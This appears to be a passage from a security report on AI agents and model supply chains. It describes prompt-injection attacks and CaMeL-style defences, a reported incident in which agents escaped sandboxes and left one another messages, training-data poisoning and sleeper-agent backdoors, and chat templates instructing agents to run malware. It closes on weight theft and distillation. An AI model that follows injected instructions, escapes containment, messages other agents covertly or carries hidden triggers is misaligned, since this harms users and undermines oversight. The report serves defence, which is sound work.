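Labels can also record who may read something. In CaMeL every value carries its sources and its permitted readers, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, and each policy is a small Python function that examines a requested action and its labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rules for combining labels in FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may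 read another, then only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}

The rule is reversed for possible authors. If those two groups could have edited the documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary, so its label has to name them all. If the assistant tried to email the summary to Ann, the email would fail the check on readers, regardless of what led the model to propose it.

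### CaMeL on AgentDojo

In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's designers say it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests support the security claim, but CaMeL completed considerably fewer tasks in them.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL, a rival system, on its own benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%) and 195 of the 629 tasks under attack (31%). SecureClaw completed 59 (61%) and 356 (57%), though a few attacks succeeded. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their set-up and had an interest in the comparison, so a more careful installation might complete more than 30% of ordinary tasks.

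In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They divided each AgentDojo assistant into several specialised agents under a coordinator, then ran 949 attacks against each of five models. With CaMeL on every agent, the attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1.5% to zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

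The few remaining attacks all exploited the way agents passed messages to each other. In a separate demonstration, a database of job applicants contained a hidden request to email their details to an outsider. The coordinator asked a database agent for a list of the applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Because the coordinator put the summary inside the instruction, the messaging agent received the hidden request as part of its orders. All three agents were running CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack on the benchmark then succeeded.

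They measured the cost most precisely on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. The cost may keep falling as models get better at anticipating what they will need. (One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also helped to design CaMeL.)

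For GPT-5.5, CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent on this version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. A benchmark of stock attacks measures CaMeL's added protection for a strong model poorly, because the main reason to install CaMeL is to stop persistent, expert attackers, whom the benchmark leaves out. These runs also used no rules about data, so they tested whether an attacker could change the plan but not whether the rule for outgoing mail catches a false address for Bob.

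### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

An agent's permissions depend on what the user asks for next, whereas a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a developer using GitLab, a site for managing software projects, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and block everything else in the developer's account. The developer then asks for a summary of the issue, which takes different permissions. The agent could erase its memory and start again with a new policy, which is safe but loses useful context. If it keeps the context, text from the issue could influence the new policy.

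Someone has to write these policies, and Willison says leaving that to users makes him nervous, because after two decades in application security he still has trouble with Amazon's access rules. Asking for approval each time is also a problem because, as Willison pointed out in 2023, people want an assistant to spare them tedious work, and someone who sees dozens of requests will start to accept them without reading.

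A language model could draft the policy from the user's request, but any mistakes it made in interpreting the request would then become rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that software should check that the policy matches the request, but notes that nobody knows how to do this fully. The difficulty is vague wording, such as "sensitive" in "do not share sensitive data", which is also the difficulty with the written policies for coding agents.

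CaMeL also can't express some reasonable rules, because it checks one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues consider a security team that requires its agent to open a ticket for every incident and to resolve or escalate the ticket before finishing. No single action breaks that rule. Before any tool runs, their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the paths the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model can use it to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it will reject some safe plans.

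Enforcing a finished policy is the easier part. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one system that ran two policies on AgentDojo, and each kept the attack success rate below 1%. AgentDojo's built-in defence was also on in those runs, so the policies alone don't account for the low rates.

### Labels that spread

A language model combines everything in its prompt, and no method can reliably identify which parts influenced a particular sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an assistant has read one stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards must be labelled untrusted, and a strict policy will stop it from sending messages or making payments for the rest of the conversation.

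Costa and colleagues measured the effect using the AgentDojo benchmark and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An ordinary agent with no policy completed about 84% of tasks, as a simple average across the benchmark's four settings, but 152 attacks succeeded. When they labelled the whole conversation and enforced their policies, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to about 42%. In the Slack setting, where agents read and post messages, it fell from 93% to 20%.

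FIDES limits the spread by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but it plans one step at a time. It can also pass the planning model a small amount of information from that text. For example, if the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, a quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can hardly fit a new instruction into a yes or no. The tests did not use this feature. FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with its policies on, and again no attack succeeded. With o1, a stronger model, its lead over the agent that labelled the whole conversation grew from 8 points to 16.

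Some of the lost tasks are ones a secure agent arguably should refuse. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as paying the bill it describes. An outsider may have written the file, and no label can show whether the bill is genuine. A company could have a person confirm such payments or accept only bills from verified suppliers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses both kinds of exception, and warns that a signature proves who wrote a document but not that its contents are safe.

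AgentDojo may overstate how well these designs work, because many of its tasks follow a predictable course. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds as it works. Every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected model, mostly because the defences blocked legitimate actions.

### Harm through permitted actions

Suppose a manager asks for a summary of three emails, and one contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The assistant reads the emails and sends the manager the empty summary. Every action follows the plan and the policy, but the manager doesn't learn about a complaint in the second email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this attack and note that a stricter policy could require the message's content to be trusted. That policy would also block every legitimate summary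 of outside email.

The same weakness appears when a supplier's proposal includes an instruction for the model to praise it. The buyer asked for an assessment, so the system has to deliver one. A reference monitor can control who receives the assessment but can't check whether it is fair.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have more of this risk, because their plans need many more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that an average AgentDojo plan had about five tool calls and four branches, while their plans for computer use had about 41 calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. (The team shares members with CaMeL's.)

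An agent's plan might include an ordinary branch such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An attacker can place an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click through to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Rules like those CaMeL applies to outgoing mail are little help here, because a click at the same coordinates might close a notice or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues considered two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's reading, and they devised an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each. They conclude that any defence against such deception will be probabilistic.

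### Whether robust models would be enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two main reasons to enforce limits outside the model, even if models keep getting better at resisting injection and the limits prevent some tasks from being completed. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user has authorised will sometimes decide wrongly. Second, a model's behaviour varies between runs and with small changes in an attacker's wording, whereas a reference monitor applies the same rule each time.

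Both answers are sound, but the paper overstates its case in saying that attackers appear always to succeed without substantially more effort. In tests where attackers could try hundreds of times, success rates fell steeply between the models of 2025 and those of mid-2026. The argument holds without the stronger claim, because even very rare failures are unacceptable to a company that can't tolerate one fraudulent payment.

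The objection is strongest where no outside rule applies. Against a false summary or a flattering assessment, most of the available protection comes from the model's own resistance and a person who checks the result. CaMeL would be of little use to a recruiter who scores CVs with a model, because a dishonest candidate wants a high score and the system has to be able to give one. For an assistant that pays invoices, however, a short rule about who may be paid can prevent much of the possible loss. The position paper accepts that designers should use both kinds of defence, as long as the outside check can refuse an action that the model has approved.

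### Whether capable models will escape their limits

The opposite objection is that limits will fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The position paper's main test case is the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments through a shared service for downloading software packages. The service would also make other web requests for an agent, so blocking the agents' direct connections had not achieved complete mediation. Agents in separate runs could also leave messages for one another in the service's storage. EchoLeak relied on a similar gap, an approved Microsoft address that would fetch outside pages.

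The paper concludes that the fault lay in the implementation, not the principles. This is a fair description of the case, but it is a weak defence of the principles because almost any escape will look like a breach of complete mediation afterwards. A company needs its engineers to find such gaps before an agent does. They have a reasonable chance with a small, purpose-built reference monitor, but much less chance with a large general-purpose service that has many features. The paper admits that containment is particularly difficult when it depends on such a service.

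Even a purpose-built interpreter can have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found one in CaMeL. Suppose a plan starts with Alice as the recipient and changes to Bob if an email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions no deadline, the change never runs, and "Alice" keeps its trusted label even though the email determined the recipient. An attacker could exploit this only in plans with this kind of structure, but a system meant to provide guarantees should not have the gap.

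Explicit rules have an advantage over training for long-term improvement. If the software enforces them correctly, removing an action from the permitted list can't bring back one that an earlier version excluded. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because training against one attack might weaken the model against another. Engineers can also check a written policy against a specification, but they can only estimate a model's resistance by testing it on a sample of attacks. These are good reasons to expect outside limits to remain useful, but neither shows that today's limits would hold against a much more capable agent.

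### Old principles and new engineering

These findings give some support to the case for network-centric security. Least privilege and complete mediation have been standard advice for half a century, and some of the remedies for the eleven attacks use only existing methods. A company whose developers use Amp, Cursor or Claude Code on its own machines could make the settings files read-only, restrict the agent to the project's folder, and block connections to unapproved servers, including DNS lookups for unknown domains. A team with good endpoint and network tools could do most of this within a week, although few would have thought to do it before agents arrived.

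Controlling information flow takes much more work. Data-loss prevention, the closest conventional tool, misses an assistant's remark that the company's largest customer is about to leave. A label marking its source would catch it, because the assistant derived the remark from the client list. Ordinary firewalls and endpoint monitors don't handle such labels, so a company needs software that attaches them when a tool reads data, carries them through each call to a model, and checks them before each action.

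The company web proxy, an old control, might be adapted for browser agents. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which works at much the same point as a proxy and applies rules to the requests a browser sends to websites, because clicks and keystrokes mean too little on their own. However, writing a useful rule requires knowing what a particular request does on a particular site, such as posting a comment or deleting a project, and ceLLMate relies on the site's developers for that information.

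Customers often can't install these controls themselves. Only Microsoft can put a label tracker inside Copilot, and only OpenAI can decide what may enter ChatGPT's memory. Customers can limit which accounts and data they connect, but they depend on the vendor for finer controls. A company's security team may get more protection by asking vendors how they separate planning from untrusted text than by adding another monitor to its own network.

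A shared standard could make that conversation easier. The Agent Control Standard calls for software outside the model to check every tool call. In September 2026, OWASP announced that the standard's developers had donated it to the project. OWASP presents it as a practical complement to its guidance on agents' identity, governance and testing. The announcement includes praise from the head of WitnessAI, which had just become a sponsor, but no test results. If vendors adopt the standard, companies may be able to buy the checkpoint instead of building it, but they would still have to write the policy for each task.

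## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

Prompt injection and jailbreaks manipulate a sound model, but an attacker can also interfere before a company obtains the model. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it behaves as an assistant. They save the weights to a file and may publish it on a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. A company downloads the file, may compress the model or fine-tune it again, and deploys it.

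| Stage | What an attacker can change | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents in the training data | A web page that the developer's software will collect |
| Fine-tuning | Example questions and answers | A job with a data contractor, or a public dataset that accepts contributions |
| Publication | The model file, or the scripts and settings that come with it | A free account on the repository, or a stolen one |
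| Compression | Weights prepared so that the harm appears only once someone compresses the model | A published model that others will want to shrink |
| Deployment | The copy on the company's own server | A break-in, or a dishonest insider |

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes research on the least familiar of these attacks, in which the rounding that compresses a model also triggers its hidden behaviour.

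Malicious code in a model file and harmful behaviour learned in training need different defences, because a scanner that finds the code will miss the behaviour. Vendors often present these threats as one danger. For example, SecurityInfoWatch's *When AI Models Become the Supply Chain Attack*, by a founder of the networking company Versa, groups poisoned data, tampered updates and hostile documents together, and puts a gateway first among its remedies.

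### Code that runs when a file opens

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and for years it was the usual way to share models. Most data formats store only values. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file:

1. One instruction names a Python function, which the loader imports.
2. Others supply the function's arguments.
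3. Another calls the function with those arguments.
4. The loader adds the result to the object it is rebuilding and moves on.

In a legitimate model file, the function might create a table and fill it with weights. But the format allows almost any function, including one that passes a command to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on the machine, placed at the front of the file so that it runs as soon as a developer loads the model. The damage happens before anyone uses the model and doesn't depend on what the model learned.

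The simplest remedy is a file format that can't hold executable code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the values of the weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has passed independent security audits. GGUF, popular for running models on personal computers, also restricts files to fixed types of data. A company that needs an old model can convert it to Safetensors on an isolated machine, which discards the executable part and keeps the weights.

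Many developers have already switched. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but it covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Older models remain in use, so the overall share has probably fallen by less than the difference between these figures.

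For files that stay in pickle, a company has three further defences, none of them complete:

- **Restricted loading.** PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has a loader that accepts only a short list of approved functions, and since version 2.6 it has been the default. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some software libraries turn it off so that their models will load.
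- **Scanning.** A scanner reads the instructions without carrying them out and reports suspicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed none of 92 malicious files, on a benchmark they had built themselves.
- **Sandboxing.** If staff first load the file on a machine with no passwords on it and no route to the internet, hostile code has little to steal and nowhere to send it.

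*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports attacks that got past a range of scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader, so relying on either alone would be unwise. Endpoint monitoring provides another chance to catch such an attack, because loading model weights should not involve opening a command shell.

These are all conventional controls, and none requires knowledge of how the model behaves. Network-centric security can provide nearly all the protection needed against malicious code in model files, and a rule against pickle files is the easiest part to implement.

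### Hostile material around the weights

A safe format for the weights doesn't make the rest of the download safe. In May 2026 someone copied the description of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI model, into a repository with a similar name and told users to run a separate script to start the model. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the count. Ordinary malware defences apply to such scripts, although this program tried to exempt itself from Microsoft's antivirus software.

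In November 2026, a researcher examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) describes two methods of attack. In two repositories, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of a GGUF file, after the weights. Software that runs models ignores that part of the file, so the model worked normally. The attackers had also altered the chat template, which is text and code that arranges a conversation into the prompt the model receives. The altered template made every answer begin with a command to extract and run the hidden program. Users could be infected only if they ran the command. In the other three repositories, the template contained instructions for agents with terminal access to download and run a script themselves.

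黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the attackers first published clean files, then changed the templates on 26 November, after people had started using the models. The repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them. Safetensors would have blocked the attached program but not the altered template, because models in that format keep their template in a separate settings file.

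Pillar Security (2025), which sells AI security, had described tampering with templates more than a year earlier. It said the platforms it notified, including Hugging Face, did not consider this a flaw of their own and left users to vet what they download.

The altered template is much like a prompt injection that comes with the model. The weights are sound and no code runs when the file opens, but the model follows hostile text in the template. This attack is easier to deal with than a malicious email because a template is short and should rarely change. A company can compare it with the original developer's version, keep using a copy it has already checked, and review any update before accepting it. These are ordinary file-integrity measures. A system-level control, such as requiring a person to approve each new command, would also have prevented the agent from running the script unnoticed.

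### The 250-document study

Poisoning changes the model's weights. In the simplest version, the attacker publishes web pages and waits for a developer to collect them as training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which implied that poisoning would become less practical as models grew and trained on more text.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random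 through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

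With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model trained on 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the usual amount of training text, more than 20 times that share. The number of poisoned documents predicted whether the attack succeeded, while their share of the data hardly mattered.

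The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The widely cited figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, a nuisance that operators would notice once someone used the trigger. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to implant more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, and that the figure may not hold for much larger models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's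 language.

Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the dataset, and that the defender has the advantage of inspecting the data after the attacker has committed to it. How much inspection helps depends on the poison. A text-quality filter could probably remove pages of gibberish but would have a harder time with plausible code that contains a security flaw.

### Clean files with bad behaviour

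Poisoning a model is much easier for an attacker who trains it than for one who has to slip documents into somebody else's dataset. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned an openly available model on ten poisoned examples. The model then reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the computer running it. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. If she had saved the model in the Safetensors format, scanners that look for code in model files would have missed the poisoning, because the file would have contained no code.

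A malware scanner looks for known hostile programs or suspicious instructions, so it won't detect harmful behavior encoded across billions of weights. Legitimate and malicious fine-tuning both change many weights slightly, so such changes don't indicate an attack. Running the file in a sandbox also reveals little, because the model only produces text, and the text is normal until an input contains the trigger.

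Controls that screen a model's inputs can also miss a backdoor. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built one triggered by the length of the input, so an ordinary conversation can set it off if it runs long enough. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the text passed about 700 tokens. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, and that three existing defences either missed it or caught it by accident. After the researchers retrained the model on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, so a company can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own data will remove a backdoor.

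### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a company check that a model file is the one its developer released. The developer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file has not changed since signing, and the signer held the secret key. Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or published hashes for this purpose.

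Signing helps protect against swapped files and impostors. If OpenAI signed Privacy Filter and users looked for its signature, the copy would fail the check. But the signature has to cover the templates and scripts as well as the weights, and users have to know whose key to expect. The attackers in the November case controlled their own accounts, so they could have put a valid signature on the altered files.

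A signature also doesn't prove that the model was sound when the developer signed it. If 250 poisoned pages had entered the training data, the developer would sign the backdoored model in good faith. Customers' signature checks would then pass, because the file had not changed since it was signed.

Provenance records list the datasets, base model, software and people involved in producing a model. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the company can work out which of its models used it. The record can identify the exact version of a dataset, but it can't show that anybody checked all 260 billion tokens. Many records are also incomplete. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, the standard summary of how a model was built and its limits. Fewer than 20% of the cards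 had anything in the section on risks and limitations. The paper adds that existing documentation standards leave out security.

A company that controls its own fine-tuning data can prevent much of the poisoning with conventional controls. It can limit who may edit the examples, log every change and have a second person review additions. An outsider then has to break in or bribe someone to tamper with the data. These controls are much less effective for pretraining data from the open web, which an attacker can poison without access to the developer's systems.

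### Tests for hidden behaviour

Ordinary testing seldom finds a backdoor because the testers would have to happen to use the trigger. In the best-known demonstration, developers trained models called "sleeper agents" to behave well in tests and turn harmful in use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts that the trigger could be as innocuous as the current year in the prompt.

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour (Microsoft, 2026). According to AI News, it assumes that the tester has the weights, that a poisoned model has memorised some of its poisoned examples, and that the trigger causes recognisable patterns inside the model. The scanner uses the memorised examples and these patterns to reconstruct possible triggers.

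*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a detection method found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The method did less well on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, recovering a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the method can certify a leading commercial model as free of backdoors.

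Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would have about ten false alarms to investigate. It would also have roughly a one-in-eight chance of missing the backdoor.

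Other methods examine the model's internal activations while it runs. The same threat analysis cites linear probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, even when researchers built the probes without using the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with and without a trigger almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Its backdoors made the model switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some of the internal features that detected the trigger did not affect what the model did next, so a detector can raise an alarm without giving engineers a way to remove the backdoor.

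Some papers' headline claims are stronger than their results. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) calls its detector production-ready, with 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, but tested it on only one backdoored model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is more careful. In a model with a trigger about deployment, its method ranked phrases such as "deploy" first. These would give an investigator a good lead but not proof, because none of them set off the backdoor.

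In almost all of these tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly with a fixed phrase as the trigger. An adaptive attacker could choose a trigger that the scanner isn't designed to find. For example, a search for suspicious phrases would presumably fail against the length-based backdoor. Almost all of the tests also need access to the model's weights or internal numbers, so a company that rents a hosted model can't run them. The company can only ask the provider where the training data came from and how the provider looks for poisoning.

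Model-level tests are therefore the only controls that examine a finished model for a learned backdoor, but they are not reliable enough to use alone. If they miss a backdoor, a rule that limits email to approved recipients would still stop the length-triggered model from sending the conversation to a stranger. An email rule would not catch the insecure code from Paxton-Fear's model, but the review and security testing that a careful company applies to its programmers' code might.

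### Poisoning outside research

Malicious model files are an established problem. Smith and Ingram mention more than 100 on Hugging Face in early 2024, and attackers were still uploading them in 2026. But nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case outside research of an attacker backdooring a deployed language model by poisoning its training. The poisoned models described above were demonstrations, and the reports on the November 2026 attackers describe changes to the files and templates, with no sign of poisoned training. SecurityInfoWatch, which urges companies to act now, still describes the first major model compromise as a future event.

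One likely reason is that criminals have easier options. A password-stealing script in a fake repository works as soon as someone runs it, while a poisoner has to wait for a developer to train on the data and then for someone to deploy the model. But some backdoors may have gone unnoticed. Antivirus companies find hostile programs every day because their products scan millions of computers for them, whereas hardly anyone routinely checks models for backdoors. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of absence than it would be for malware.

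Companies that download models should begin with the file controls, which are cheap and address attacks that are already happening. Whether they need a backdoor scanner depends more on where the models come from. Companies whose staff download fine-tuned copies from unknown accounts need one more than companies that use only models from a few established developers, because anyone with $100 and an hour could have planted a backdoor in a fine-tuned copy.

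## Copying a model or the data inside it

Attackers can copy a model by breaking into the developer's systems and taking the weights, or by signing up as customers, collecting the model's answers and training their own model on them. Conventional controls provide most of the defence against break-ins but do much less to stop copying by customers, because the provider has agreed to answer their questions. Confidential data can also leak through a model's answers or from a server that handles the prompts.

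### Theft of the weights

A thief who has a model's weights can run the model, remove its refusals with a little further training, and search in private for attacks that also work on the original.

The standard framework for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights and defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop.

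| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck on many targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Much of the advice for protecting model weights would apply to any secret file. Developers should keep all copies on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can read them, and harden the software through which everyone else uses the model. Most staff never need to copy the weights. A researcher can send prompts and receive text, while only a program has permission to load the files. If exporting the files also requires a second person's approval, an intruder who takes over one researcher's laptop can prompt the model but can't steal the weights.

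AI companies often leak credentials, and some of these give access to private models. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a private key in public code. Anyone could use the key to query at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which seemed to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. It gave access to the models' answers but not, as far as anyone reported, to their weights. The security company Wiz found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had exposed working credentials on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One company's tokens gave access to a thousand private models on Hugging Face and may have exposed their weights, since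 a token that can read a model there can normally download it.

A developer's internal access limits don't protect copies of its model held by others. Two such copies have leaked without a break-in. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online shortly after Meta started sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

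### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model, so an administrator of that computer could copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with special hardware:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory that the machine's own operating system and administrators can't read.
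2. It measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip.
3. A separate server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights, and the model runs inside the protected area.

RAND recommends confidential computing for weights in use. It is a conventional control, since the hardware would protect a payroll database in the same way. It can't help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights from inside, and it is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the signing keys used to verify that a server is running approved software on genuine hardware. A developer that rents machines in somebody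 else's data centre therefore still has to trust the people with physical access to them.

### A cap on outbound traffic

Model weights are unusually large for stolen data, and a defender can exploit this. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which is about 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the network lets only one megabyte per second leave the area where they are stored:

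1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Over an uncapped connection of ten gigabits per second, the same theft would take about 13 minutes and could be over before anyone reads an alert. With the cap, the security team has more than a week to notice it.

The model can still answer users under the cap because text takes little bandwidth. A million answers a day at 2,000 characters each come to about two gigabytes, or 23 kilobytes per second, so the cap would allow some 40 times that traffic. A provider with hundreds of millions of answers a day would need a higher cap, which would let a thief copy data out proportionally faster.

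The theft could also take less than 11.6 days. A thief who first compressed the weights from 16 bits per parameter to 4 would have a quarter as much to send and could finish in under three days, with a somewhat worse copy. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy. Using two exits with separate caps would halve the time again. The limit doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a disk, and it helps little if nobody watches the traffic. But a fixed limit on bytes works without identifying the weights, so a thief can't defeat it by encrypting or disguising them.

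Some developers have adopted these ideas. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had limited outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights and required two people to authorise access to them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how strongly to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections by default unless someone approved them. These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily test them. Anthropic also said it had not designed its protections to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target it specifically, so they fall short of RAND's upper levels.

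### Copying through permitted questions

Model extraction avoids all of these defences, because the copier never touches the weights. The usual method is distillation:

1. The copier writes a large number of prompts that exercise a valuable skill, such as fixing faulty code.
2. The target model answers them, and the copier stores each prompt with its answer.
3. The copier discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
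4. The copier trains another model (the student) to produce the stored answers.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the following quantity, where *p* is the probability that the student currently gives to a stored answer:

loss = −average of log *p*(answer | prompt)

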